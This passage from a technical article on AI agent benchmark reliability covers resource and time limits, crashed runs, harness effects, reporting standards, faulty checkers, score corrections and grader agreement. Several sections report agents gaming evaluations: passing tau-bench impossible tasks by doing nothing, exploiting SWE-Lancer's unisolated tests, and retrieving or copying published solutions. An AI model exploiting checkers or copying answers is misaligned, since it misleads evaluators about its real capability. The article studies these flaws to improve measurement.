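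Anthropic recommends setting two numbers for each resource: an amount guaranteed to every container, and a higher ceiling at which the system kills it. The gap between them allows for brief spikes, and the ceiling stops testers from making the tasks easier with a bigger machine. The ceiling should be low enough that scores at the two levels agree within noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, three times the recommended amount met that condition. However, a small test can hardly ever detect a difference, so almost any ceiling would satisfy this rule. Requiring evidence that the scores differ by less than a set margin, such as 2 points, would avoid this problem.

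The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic ran 227 SWE-bench problems ten times each and found that providing five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points. It advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points unless the testers have documented and matched their resource settings. The 3-point threshold is too low to also cover task-sampling noise.

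### Time limits

Time limits had a larger effect on some agents than memory did. Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of the failed runs on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version, timed out. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI harness to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code. The checker inspects whatever the agent has left behind, so a run that times out can still pass, and 11.8% of the timed-out runs did.

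They then allowed some agents up to 32 times the original time limit. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 had scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex harness than in Terminus-2, a simpler harness from the benchmark's developers. With more time, most of that gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from about 30 points to 5. Most of Codex's advantage was therefore speed, which matters to someone waiting for a result but doesn't mean that agents can solve more tasks with it.

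Extra time doesn't help every agent equally. Wiedmann and colleagues found that a longer time limit improved results for agents doing scientific work only when the agent had enough information about the task or a capable enough model. Terminal-Bench 4.0 largely avoids this unequal effect by allowing eight hours for every task, which leading models rarely exceed.

### What to do with a crashed run

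When a run crashes, the tester can count it as a failure, leave it out, or repeat it. Suppose an agent attempts 400 tasks and 20 runs (5%) crash. It passes 304 of the other 380, or 80%. The right-hand column of the table covers the case where the crashed tasks are harder and the agent would have passed only 40% of them. This is plausible when crashes come from heavy memory use or long running times.

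| Rule for the 20 crashed runs | Score if those tasks are as easy as the rest | Score if the agent would pass 40% of them |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| Leave out | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| Repeat until the run finishes | 80.0% | 78.0% |

The rule alone can shift the score by 4 points, about as much as the 95% margin for a suite of this size. In general, if a share c of runs crashes, the agent passes a share p of the finished runs, and it would have passed a share q of the crashed ones, then

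error from counting crashes as failures = −c × q

error from leaving crashes out = c × (p − q).

Excluding crashed runs doesn't bias the score if crashes happen at random, but it inflates the score if they happen more often on hard tasks. Repeating the crashed runs is usually best when the agent didn't cause the crash, because the score then covers every task.

Repeating a run is unfair if the agent caused the failure, for example by starting so many programs that it filled the memory, or by trying the same thing over and over until time ran out. The agent then gets a second chance that other agents didn't get. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) therefore leaves out runs lost to infrastructure faults but scores any run that reaches a limit on steps, time or tokens. *cua-speedrun* repeats runs after infrastructure failures and scores those that end because of the agent. *The Scaffold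 Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) counts infrastructure errors as failures, which affected one task in 50 for each agent.

It isn't always clear whether the agent or the infrastructure caused a failure. If a container is killed for using too much memory, that is the agent's failure if the limit was a published part of the task, but an infrastructure failure if the tester's system enforced the limit more strictly than the benchmark intended. Testers should write the rule for classifying such cases before they see the results, and apply it to every agent. *OS-Omni* (2026), a benchmark that covers several operating systems, recommends reporting failed machine resets, simulator crashes and checker errors separately, so that readers can see how many there were.

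Buchanan and colleagues had to discard roughly 27% of the recorded runs before analysing why agents failed, because infrastructure errors had ended those runs. At that rate, if agents would have passed the discarded runs 20 percentage points less often than the finished ones, discarding them would raise the score by 5.4 points.

In an early case of missing tasks, OpenAI reported scores for its o3 and o4-mini models on 477 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI attributed the omission to infrastructure problems. The 23 missing tasks are 4.6% of the suite. A score of 70% on 477 tasks could correspond to anything from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on how many of the 23 the model would have solved. A fair comparison with another model would use only the 477 tasks for both.

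### Copies of websites and live sites

Benchmark builders can avoid many environment failures by running their own copies of websites, as WebArena does with its online shop and forum. A copy can start every run with the same products, accounts and messages. The builders can also block the rest of the internet, so an agent cannot look up the benchmark's answers.

Tasks that depend on live sites can break. Dong and colleagues examined 23 recorded failures from AssistantBench, whose tasks use the open web, and attributed five (21.7%) to broken tasks, with causes including CAPTCHAs and search engines that no longer worked. They found no broken tasks among 23 failures from WebArena, which uses copies of sites. The samples are small, and a 95% Wilson interval for AssistantBench runs from about 10% to 42%. Using copies also didn't prevent grading errors, since WebArena's checkers had wrongly rejected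 five correct results.

Copies are less realistic, however, because real websites change their layout, show cookie notices and update while the agent is reading. An agent that does well on a fixed copy of a shop may fail on a real one for these reasons. Even a CAPTCHA can be a legitimate part of a test of whether an agent can do the job on today's web, but it is an environment fault in a test of how well the agent reads and uses web pages.

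Coding benchmarks face a similar choice about internet access. Liu and Han first let agents use the web on SWE-bench Verified. Of 439 runs with DeepSeek and Qwen models, 312 retrieved the published solution from GitHub. The scored runs that did so passed 96% of the time, compared with 71% for runs that never used the network. The two groups may have contained different tasks, but Liu and Han reasonably discarded all the results and cut off access. They then had to drop eight tasks whose checkers needed a public web service.

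Containers don't completely isolate a suite from the outside world either. Terminal-Bench 2.0's containers had fixed contents, but agents could still download packages and data. The release notes for version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench team, 2026) list nine tasks affected by changes in such outside sources.

Copies of websites are better than live sites for comparing agents or tracking progress over months, because a live site may have changed between two tests. Live sites are better for estimating how well an agent will perform for its users now. A tester who uses live sites can at least run the competing agents during the same hours, so that outages and redesigns affect all of them, and check that the reference answers are still correct.

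### The harness as part of what is scored

Every score measures a model together with its harness, which determines what the model sees, which tools it has, how much of the earlier conversation it keeps and when it must stop.

Changing only the step limit moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's score on OSWorld-Verified by 20 points, and token limits can also matter. Liu and Han found that Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower on 445 SWE-bench tasks in the OpenCode harness than in two others. In 34 of the OpenCode runs, the model's reply reached the maximum length and the harness ended the run instead of asking the model to continue, and 33 of those runs failed. When Liu and Han raised the maximum for the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 runs (p = 0.076), which suggests that the cut-offs caused part of the lower score.

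In desktop and web tasks, the harness also determines whether the model receives a screenshot, a text list of the buttons and fields on the screen, or both. A list lets the model select a button by name instead of working out where to click in a screenshot. But a list can omit information that is obvious in the screenshot, such as which label belongs to which chart. Two scores for the same model are therefore not directly comparable if the screen was represented differently.

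Even the interface used to access a model can affect its score. Epoch AI cites a report by the Chinese developer MiniMax that its model scored 23 points higher on tau-bench, a customer-service benchmark, when accessed through MiniMax's own interface than through a widely used standard one.

### Why leaderboards show larger harness effects

The public results for Terminal-Bench 2.0 include several models that ran in more than one harness.

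| Model | Number of harnesses | Gap between highest and lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 8 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 3 | 6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 4 | 4 |

Vats and Golev found smaller differences between harnesses, of 0 to 8 percentage points, in a controlled comparison. They ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a related benchmark. Qwen 3.6 Plus passed 48% of tasks in Goose and 50% in both OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK. MiniMax M2.5 passed 38% in Goose and 46% in the other two.

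The contrast probably arises mainly because leaderboard entries differ in more than the harness. Different teams submit them at different times, and may choose different reasoning settings or software versions. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that the benchmark's rules require five runs per task and forbid changes to the limits on time, processors, memory and storage. But Anthropic found that two systems can apply the same memory figures differently.

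Vats and Golev used the same hosting service, route to the model and 15-minute limit for every run. They gave all three harnesses nearly the same system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the task. This made the comparison more controlled, but harnesses normally have different system prompts, so the differences between the products as sold could be larger.

The experiment was also too small to rule out larger effects. With 50 tasks and one run of each, the 95% interval for the 8-point gap is 0 to 18 points. For Qwen, the interval for the gap between Goose and OpenCode extends from 12 points in OpenCode's favour to 8 in Goose's. Some of the leaderboard's gaps are small enough to fall within these intervals.

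An environment fault can also look like a harness effect. Buchanan and colleagues describe fixes by the Chinese developer Z.ai that made Terminal-Bench 2.0 work properly with Claude Code. One fix installed a package whose absence crashed the agent. The environment fixes alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. The paper that introduced the benchmark had reported 52.1% and 57.8% for the same model in two harnesses. Such faults can therefore be large enough to cause the gap between those two scores, though the similarity doesn't prove that the missing software did.

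### Harness swaps compared with plain reruns

A problem with most harness comparisons is that results also differ between two runs of the same harness. To address this, Liu and Han tested seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal harness mini-SWE-agent, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. On the 45 hardest tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a rerun changed the pass/fail result on a median of 13% of tasks. Switching the harness also changed 13%, while switching the model changed 26%.

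Four of the models also attempted the 445 other tasks. In eight of the 12 comparisons between two harnesses running the same model, the 90% interval for the difference lay within 5 points of zero. No harness was consistently best. OpenCode did badly with Qwen3.8-27B, but with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash it led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hardest tasks. With the same model on the larger set, the two were less than 2 points apart.

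In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue, by contrast, that the harness often matters more than the model for long tasks and models of similar ability. They tested three models in three harnesses on 100 SWE-bench tasks, with two runs each. Changing the harness moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one harness moved the score by 2.5 to 5 points.

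The comparison depends heavily on the choice of models and harnesses. The three models were close together on a public leaderboard, while the harnesses ranged from one without retries or checks to one with automatic checking and the ability to return to an earlier state. These choices kept the differences between models small and made those between harnesses large. The comparison also allowed only 50 steps per task, while Liu and Han allowed 300. A tight limit may penalise a simple harness that needs more steps to recover from mistakes. Together, the two studies show that a harness can matter a great deal, but switching between mature products often changes little.

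Other results fit this pattern. *Harness-Bench* (2026) compared seven harnesses on 274 general tasks. Scores differed between harnesses by 5.0 to 9.5 points for nine models, but by 39.2 points for a Qwen model. In *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), which tests agents on AI research, three models ranked in the same order in all three harness settings. The harness can have a much larger effect on scores in a specialised field. On *SpatialBench* (2025), a test of biological data analysis, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 38.4% in a basic harness, 48.1% in Claude Code and 61.7% in a harness called Latch.

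A poor connection between harness and benchmark can affect scores more than all of these factors. Liu and Han cite an earlier study in which the same harness scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter (the code that links it to the benchmark) and 73.4% with a complete one. A very low score in an unfamiliar harness is therefore more likely to come from a faulty connection than from a weak model, so the tester should read some trajectories before publishing the score.

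Harnesses can also differ in cost, but cost measurements need the same care. Vats and Golev report that OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Their figures for Goose with Qwen work out to about 750 tokens per turn, which is implausibly low if Goose resends the whole conversation to the model each turn. Goose may count tokens differently, a possibility they mention. Liu and Han calculated costs from each run's token counts and found that the most expensive harness cost between 3% and about 300% more than the cheapest, depending on the model.

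The right harness depends on the purpose of the test. Epoch AI suggests a standard harness for comparing models and a leading commercial product for measuring a model's best performance. Zhang and colleagues recommend testing at least two models in two harnesses to see whether the better model stays better when the harness changes. Liu and Han's results show that each harness comparison should also include a rerun.

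### What a report must disclose

In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began their audit after finding two SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model that differed by about ten points. They could not tell from the published material which one to cite. They scored papers from 0 to 1 on how fully each described its tests. Eight papers that introduced agent benchmarks, including OSWorld and WebArena, averaged 0.38, while four that introduced written or short programming tests averaged 0.66. One person did the scoring and some judgements were close, so the exact averages matter less than what the papers left out.

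None of the eight agent papers gave the cost of running the model, and none identified the exact contents of its environment. A container's digest would identify those contents, because it is a code calculated from them and changes whenever they do. The container's name and version label are not enough, because someone can later attach the same label to different contents.

The table combines the fields in that audit, the harness details that Zhang and colleagues ask for, and the resource settings that mattered in Anthropic's experiment.

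| Part of the test | What another tester needs to know |
|---|---|
| Suite | Version, exact list of tasks attempted, version of the checkers |
| Environment | Digest of the container or machine image, reset method, internet access, dates of any tests on live sites |
| Resources | Guaranteed and maximum memory and processor power, storage, time limit, number of runs in parallel |
| Model | Exact version, hosting company and interface, temperature and reasoning settings, dates of the runs |
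| Harness | Version, system prompt, tools, screen representation, treatment of long conversations |
| Limits | Maximum steps, length of each reply, total tokens |
| Runs | Attempts per task, method of combining them, number of crashes and timeouts, rule for handling each |
| Cost | Tokens used, running time, price |

The date matters because companies sometimes change the model behind an existing name. Once the old version is gone, nobody can repeat the runs, even with complete disclosure, but others can still check the grading from the saved trajectories and final states.

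## Faulty tasks and automatic checkers that misgrade

People who reread saved trajectories sometimes find that a verdict was wrong even though the machine and network worked normally. The cause may be an impossible or unclear task, or a faulty checker. A checker produces a false negative when it fails a correct result and a false positive when it passes an incorrect one.

### How a verdict goes wrong

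In some tasks, the stored answer is wrong, so the checker always rejects the correct one. One OSWorld task asks for the "medium price" in a table, with the average filled in for empty cells. The stored answer is 24.93, but reviewers at Epoch AI calculated 25.27.

An agent that knows exactly how to use a program can still fail a task if the instructions are ambiguous. Another OSWorld task asks the agent to align the first text box to the right on one slide, to the centre on the next and to the left on a third. This could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. On two of the slides, several boxes form a group, so "the first textbox" could mean the group or only its top box. The checker requires the text to be aligned in the top box alone. One of Epoch AI's two reviewers thought this was the best guess at the intended meaning, while the other thought the task too ambiguous to be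 valid.

A checker can also reject a good result that its builders did not foresee. One task was to customise the background of the code editor VS Code. XLANG Lab had marked it as impossible because the built-in settings were not enough. Some models found an extension that did the job, but they failed the task because the checker accepted only a declaration that it was impossible.

Other checkers are too lax and pass work that should fail. In one OSWorld task, a spreadsheet opens at 260% zoom and the user wants to zoom out a little to make the cells easier to click. The checker only tests whether the zoom level has gone down, so an agent that zooms out to an unreadable 10% passes.

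An agent can sometimes pass a task without doing anything. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) examined the customer-service benchmark tau-bench, where 38% of the airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that cannot be changed. An agent passes these by leaving the booking data unchanged, so a program that did nothing scored 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scored 35%. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs, the workspace was not properly separated from the tests, so an agent could get a perfect score without solving any task.

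It can be hard to say whether the instruction or the checker is at fault. In an OSWorld task about renting a car from the 10th to the 11th of the month, the checker requires the time to be noon on both dates, a detail missing from the instruction. Either adding "at noon" to the instruction or changing the checker to accept any time would fix the task.

### An audit of 150 recorded failures

In July 2026, Dong and colleagues estimated how often such faults cause wrong verdicts by auditing public records of runs that five benchmarks had graded as failures. The desktop runs came from OSWorld-Verified, 20 from each of three agents, and were spread across applications. The web runs came from AgentRewardBench, a public collection of agent trajectories, and were spread across agents. They used eight of the 158 runs to develop their grading instructions and audited the other 150.

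Each run received one of four labels: a genuine failure by the agent, correct work that the checker had rejected, a broken task, or unclear. Two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet, labelled every run from its screenshots, actions and written reasoning. Two groups of people then separately reviewed 104 runs without seeing the models' labels. These were the 74 runs where the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause of failure, and a sample of 30 where they agreed. The other 46 runs kept the label both models had chosen.

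Of the 150 failure verdicts, 23 (15.3%) were wrong, with a 95% confidence interval of 10.4% to 22.0%. The intervals for individual suites in the table use the Wilson formula.

| Suite | Failures audited | Correct work rejected | Broken tasks | Unclear | Wrong verdicts (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 57 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 17.5% (10–29%) |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 21.7% (10–42%) |
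| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 2 | 13.0% (5–32%) |
| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% (0–14%) |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 21.7% (10–42%) |
| All | 150 | 16 | 7 | 5 | 15.3% (10.4–22.0%) |

In one WebArena run, the agent had to find which of the top ten posts in a forum recommended a single book. It correctly listed all five, but the checker rejected the answer. WorkArena, whose tasks take place in the business software ServiceNow, had no wrong verdicts. Its checkers test particular fields in database records, which probably allow fewer unexpected but correct results than free text does.

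The audit covered only 23 to 57 runs per suite, so it is better evidence that misgrading is common than that one suite is worse than another. The graders also disagreed about many runs, so the exact percentage depends partly on judgement.

The 15.3% is a share of failures, so its effect on a score depends on how many tasks the agent fails. Suppose an agent scores 60% and the audit's rates apply to its failures. Then the checker rejected correct work on 4.3% of all tasks, and another 1.9% were broken. Counting the rejected work as passes and leaving out the broken tasks gives a corrected score of (60 + 4.3) / (100 − 1.9), or 65.5%.

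That correction assumes that every recorded pass was deserved. Dong and colleagues did not check this, because they sampled only failures. Zhu and colleagues found that WebArena's checkers overestimated performance by 1.4% to 5.2%, partly because the checkers accepted replies that included the right answer among irrelevant material. So WebArena wrongly fails some attempts and wrongly passes others. These errors partly cancel in the overall score, but both can mislead someone using the individual verdicts to learn which tasks an agent can do.

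Wrong passes were much more common on KernelBench, a test of writing fast code for graphics processors. Its checker ran each program on random numbers but never changed the input's shape or memory layout. It therefore passed programs that worked only for the tested layout, which raised the measured share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points.

### What repairs did to OSWorld and WebArena

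When XLANG Lab fixed over 300 reported issues in OSWorld in July 2025, it mostly changed the checkers and left the instructions alone, to keep new scores comparable with old ones. It made many of the checkers more tolerant, so that they accepted a range of shades for a colour or ignored a dollar sign in a spreadsheet cell. For tasks with several good outcomes, the lab added more reference results and gave full marks for matching any of them.

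Website changes had been one of the larger problems. Many checkers looked for a particular element in a page's code and failed once the site's owner redesigned the page. Zhu and colleagues found that such changes had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in OSWorld's section for the Chrome browser. They estimated that this lowered the score of the agent UI-TARS there by 28 points, the largest drop that 13 broken tasks out of 46 can cause. Those 13 tasks could lower a score on the whole suite of 369 tasks by at most 3.5 points.

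The repair did not remove all the faults. Epoch AI later reviewed every task and judged that about 10% still had serious errors. Dong and colleagues also audited runs from the repaired version of OSWorld, and 17.5% of the failure verdicts on those runs were wrong. Epoch AI adds that corrections can look like progress, because making a task solvable raises an agent's score even if the agent hasn't changed.

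*WebArena Verified* is a similar repair of WebArena. Its developers audited all 812 tasks. The old checkers often just searched an agent's reply for the expected text. The new ones require a reply in a fixed format and compare values by type. In an example from ServiceNow's *Welcome to WebArena-Verified*, a reply that lists months as "Jan", "Feb" and "March" matches a reference answer that spells them out. On the one agent the developers evaluated, the repairs reduced false negatives by about 11%.

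Some checks also became stricter. Under the old rules, an agent asked to look up data could pass by opening the right page, even if it never reported the data. It now fails because the checker also requires the agent to state what kind of task it performed.

Since the new checkers work from a saved reply and a record of the browser's network traffic, testers can regrade old runs without restarting the websites. Grading the same runs with the old and new checkers is the cleanest way to measure the effect of a repair, because any difference in the score comes from the grading and not from random variation between runs.

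### Terminal-Bench 2.1

Terminal-Bench provides the best evidence of how repairs affect a whole leaderboard. Buchanan and colleagues found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0, although its developers had reviewed the tasks and tested them for exploits before release. The instruction and the checker did not match in 16 tasks, something outside the benchmark had changed in 12, and the environment or its resource limits were at fault in eight. Some tasks had more than one defect.

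A task called query-optimize asks the agent to speed up a database query. The checker also required every byte of the database file to stay the same, which the instruction did not mention. Version 2.1 states the requirement.

Buchanan and colleagues ran 19 agents on both versions. The table shows average pass rates for eight of the repaired tasks.

| Task | What the repair changed | Version 2.0 | Version 2.1 |
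|---|---|---|---|
| polyglot-c-py | Checker | 5.0% | 80.0% |
| caffe-cifar-10 | Instruction, environment, checker, resource limits | 5.0% | 69.2% |
| polyglot-rust-c | Checker | 5.0% | 66.7% |
| torch-tensor-parallelism | Instruction, memory limit | 15.0% | 66.7% |
| sam-cell-seg | Instruction, checker | 0.0% | 53.3% |
| query-optimize | Instruction, time limit | 50.0% | 43.3% |
| build-pov-ray | Reference solution | 75.0% | 68.3% |
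| make-doom-for-mips | Reference solution | 6.7% | 1.7% |

Together, the changes in all 28 tasks raise the average score on the full suite by about 4.2 points. The first five tasks in the table account for 3.4 of those points. Each of the 89 tasks is worth 1.1 points, so a few faulty tasks can have a large effect in a suite this small.

Small changes in pass rates are weaker evidence, because the agents made new attempts at the tasks on each version. For build-pov-ray and make-doom-for-mips, only the reference solution, which agents never see, needed repair. Pass rates on these two tasks still fell by 5 to 7 points, probably because of random variation between runs.

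Repairing 28 tasks changed individual agents' scores by as much as 12 points. Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code gained over 7 points more than expected from the general trend and rose three places. The two weakest agents, which had scored below 40%, dropped slightly. Of the repaired tasks, 19 were hard, so agents that rarely solve hard tasks had little to gain from the repairs.

The size of a gain also depends on how the maintainers fix mismatches between instructions and checkers. Z.ai's earlier repair included rewriting instructions to state what the checker tested. Version 2.1 more often changed the checker to accept any correct solution. Buchanan and colleagues preferred changing the checker because an instruction that describes the test can give away part of the solution and make the task easier than its author intended.

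### SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public coding tasks taken from the histories of real software projects. When OpenAI stopped using the older SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). It withdrew the recommendation in July 2026, after an audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, found that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks were broken.

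An automated filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. OpenAI then reviewed these in two ways. In the first, AI agents inspected and ran the code, and a researcher made the final judgement that 200 tasks (27.4% of the suite) were broken. Separately, five experienced engineers reviewed each flagged task and classed 249 (34.1%) as broken. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter did not flag, so both counts exclude any broken tasks it missed.

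OpenAI sorted the faults into four types:

- tests that demand a particular implementation which the instruction never asked for
- instructions that leave out a requirement the tests enforce
- instructions that point towards the wrong behaviour
- tests that check too little, so that incomplete work passes

This mix of faults comes from how the tasks were made. A programmer who writes a test for a real project wants to check one particular change, and may have discussed it at length with colleagues. The test can be good for that purpose but unfair to an agent that sees only a short description and solves the problem another way.

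Agents can pass some "broken" tasks. The best score on the public tasks had reached 80.3%, although the engineers counted only 65.9% of the tasks as sound. In another 9.4%, the main fault was tests that check too little. A model that passed every task in both groups would score only 75.3%, so the remaining 5 points of the best score must come from tasks that the engineers considered too strict, incomplete or misleading.

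Adding 30 points to a model's score would be a bad correction for the faulty tasks, because the model might already have passed some of them. It could have guessed a missing requirement from the surrounding code, which is a real skill, or it might have seen the original solution. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

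### How misgrading shrinks the gap between agents

Two numbers describe a checker's accuracy. Its sensitivity is the share of correct results that it passes, and its specificity is the share of incorrect results that it fails. If t is the share of tasks that an agent really completes, then

observed score = t × sensitivity + (1 − t) × (1 − specificity).

The first term is the work that deserved to pass and did, and the second is the work that passed by mistake. For two agents graded with the same accuracy, subtracting one score from the other gives

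observed gap = true gap × (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, the factor is 0.85. Agents that really complete 80% and 70% of the tasks score 73% and 64.5%, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.5. If the share of tasks on which the agents disagree stays the same, the tester needs 1.38 times as many tasks (1 / 0.85²) for the same chance of detecting the gap.

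The checker in this example underrates strong agents and overrates weak ones. An agent that completes 20% of the tasks scores 22%, because the checker mistakenly passes some of its many incorrect results. Wrong passes and wrong failures cancel out for an agent that completes a third of the tasks.

A tester who knows both rates can turn the formula round:

t = (observed score − (1 − specificity)) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

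Sensitivity and specificity are both hard to measure. An audit of failures cannot measure specificity, and it gives sensitivity only when combined with the score. Suppose that 10.7% of an agent's recorded failures were correct work, as in the audit by Dong and colleagues, and that all its passes were deserved. At a score of 60%, the checker's sensitivity is 60 / 64.3, or 93%. At a score of 30%, it is only 80%. Correcting the score also widens the margin of error. Dividing by the factor of 0.85 increases a margin of ±4.1 points to ±4.8, before allowing for uncertainty about the two rates.

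### Unsolvable tasks matter most near the top

Suppose that 5% of a suite's tasks are unsolvable and that every agent fails them. No agent can score above 95%, and a true gap of 10 points on the sound tasks appears as 9.5. These effects are modest, but the share of an agent's failures that come from unsolvable tasks grows quickly as its score rises:

share of failures = share of unsolvable tasks / (1 − score).

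| Score | Failed tasks | Share of failures from unsolvable tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 20% | 25% |
| 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 94% | 6% | 83% |

If 5% of a suite's tasks are impossible, a developer who studies the failures of an agent that scores 90% would spend half the time on tasks nobody can pass. The impossible tasks also make progress look slower than it is. If the agent improves from 90% to 92.5%, its total failures fall by a quarter, but its failures on solvable tasks fall by half, from 5% of the suite to 2.5%.

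An audit's rate of wrong verdicts applies only to agents about as capable as the ones audited. As agents improve, they really fail fewer tasks, but the faulty tasks remain, so wrong verdicts make up a larger share of the recorded failures. For the agent with the leading score on OSWorld-Verified, 90.2%, that share could be well above the 17.5% that Dong and colleagues found.

### Why scores move more than ranks

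After the Terminal-Bench repairs, the order of the 19 agents stayed much the same. Buchanan and colleagues measured this with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. If d is the number of places that an agent moves and N the number of agents, then, without ties,

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (N × (N² − 1)).

The result was 0.958, with a 95% interval of 0.881 to 0.979. For 19 agents, that corresponds to a sum of squared moves of about 48, or a typical move of 1.6 places, and no agent moved more than three places.

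The formula for the observed score explains why the order can survive a large change in scores. If the checker is equally accurate for every agent, each observed score is the true score multiplied by one constant, plus another. This can move all the scores a long way, but it cannot change their order as long as the checker does better than chance. The Terminal-Bench results roughly fit such a line:

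version 2.1 score = 2.1 + 1.04 × version 2.0 score (in percentage points).

An agent scoring 50% would rise to 54.1%, and one scoring 80% would rise to 85.3%. The gap between them would widen by about one percentage point, as expected when misgrading decreases.

Real agents do not lie exactly on the line, and the deviations matter when scores are close. If a repair raises the lower-scoring agent's score by 4 points more than the other's, the two will change places if they were 2 points apart, but not if they were 20 points apart. A high correlation across a wide range of agents is therefore little help in choosing between the top two. Zhu and colleagues cite a finding that 24% of the top 50 positions on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard were wrong because incomplete tests had passed faulty code.

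Some of the rank changes on Terminal-Bench would probably have happened without any repairs. An 89-task suite can rarely separate agents with adjacent ranks, so rerunning all 19 agents would have moved some of them by a place or two.

Larger changes in rank are likely when a checker misgrades some agents more than others. Suppose that agent A correctly completes 82% of the tasks and agent B 78%, and that no incorrect work passes. Agent A often edits files with scripts, which produces correct results that the checker wasn't written to accept, so the checker passes only 90% of its correct work. Agent B uses the menus, as the task builders did, and the checker passes 96% of its correct work. A therefore scores 73.8% and B 74.9%, which ranks the worse agent first.

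Lax checkers can change the ranking of agents in the same way if only some agents exploit them, because those agents may pass tasks they cannot do. For this reason, the program that did nothing ranked above a working agent on tau-bench's airline tasks. Closing a shortcut will lower some scores a great deal and leave others unchanged.

### Why more runs do not help

Repeated runs cannot correct a checker that rejects the same good answer every time, and they can make the reported interval more misleading. In the earlier example, an agent completes 80% of 369 tasks, with an ICC of 0.7. If misgrading lowers its score by 3 points, the margin for one full run is ±2.2 points, counting only run noise, and the interval contains the true score about a quarter of the time. Five full runs narrow the margin to ±1.0 points, and the interval almost never contains the true score. Adding tasks has the same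 effect if the new ones have faults at the same rate.

A flaky checker can grade identical work differently each time. Repeating the task averages out this variation, but the average can still be wrong. If the checker fails correct work one time in five, an agent that always does the task correctly will score about 80% over many runs.

Repeated runs can identify tasks that deserve a closer look, such as those that almost every agent fails. But the pass rate doesn't show whether a task is faulty or just hard. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, polyglot-c-py and train-fasttext both had faulty checkers, and agents passed each task 5.0% of the time. After the repairs, they passed polyglot-c-py 80.0% of the time and train-fasttext 3.3%.

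## How far human and model graders agree

Auditing a benchmark's checker requires judgment, and that judgment can be wrong too. Scoring open-ended web tasks also requires judgment, because when an agent recommends a hotel from a live booking site, for example, a program has no single stored answer to compare it with. For long workflows, builders often write a list of criteria, called a rubric, and a grader decides whether the agent met each one. The grader may be a person or a model judge, which is a language model that reads the instruction and the trajectory and returns a verdict.

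### Agreement beyond chance

Raw agreement is the share of trajectories on which two graders give the same verdict. It can be high even if both are guessing. Two graders who each pass 90% of trajectories at random will agree on 82% of them, since both pass 81% and both fail 1%. Cohen's kappa, a measure from 1960, subtracts this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

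Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The table shows how much kappa varies with the pass rate when raw agreement is fixed at 90%. The last row is an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026).

| Share each grader passes | Expected agreement | Kappa at 90% raw agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.80 |
| 15% | 74.5% | 0.61 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.44 |

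Kappas from suites with very different pass rates are hard to compare. If both graders pass everything, kappa is undefined, because the formula divides zero by zero. A high kappa also doesn't prove that either grader is right, since two graders can make the same mistakes.

### Agreement in the audit of 150 failures

Dong and colleagues used both model and human graders in their audit of recorded failures, so they could measure how well each pair agreed.

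| Graders | Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet | Was the failure verdict right? | 92.7% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet | Why did the agent fail? | – | 0.41 |
| Two human groups | Was the failure verdict right? | 85.6% | 0.59 |
| One human group and one model | Was the failure verdict right? | 76.0–81.7% | 0.19–0.32 |

The human figures cover only the 104 trajectories that people reviewed. These included every case on which the model graders had disagreed, so they were unusually difficult, and the figures understate ordinary agreement.

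The selection doesn't explain the whole gap, though. Even if each human group had agreed with each model on all of the other 46 trajectories, raw agreement between people and models would be 83% to 87% over the full 150, compared with 92.7% between the two models. The models probably share some grading tendencies that people don't, so a second model is a poor substitute for a human check.

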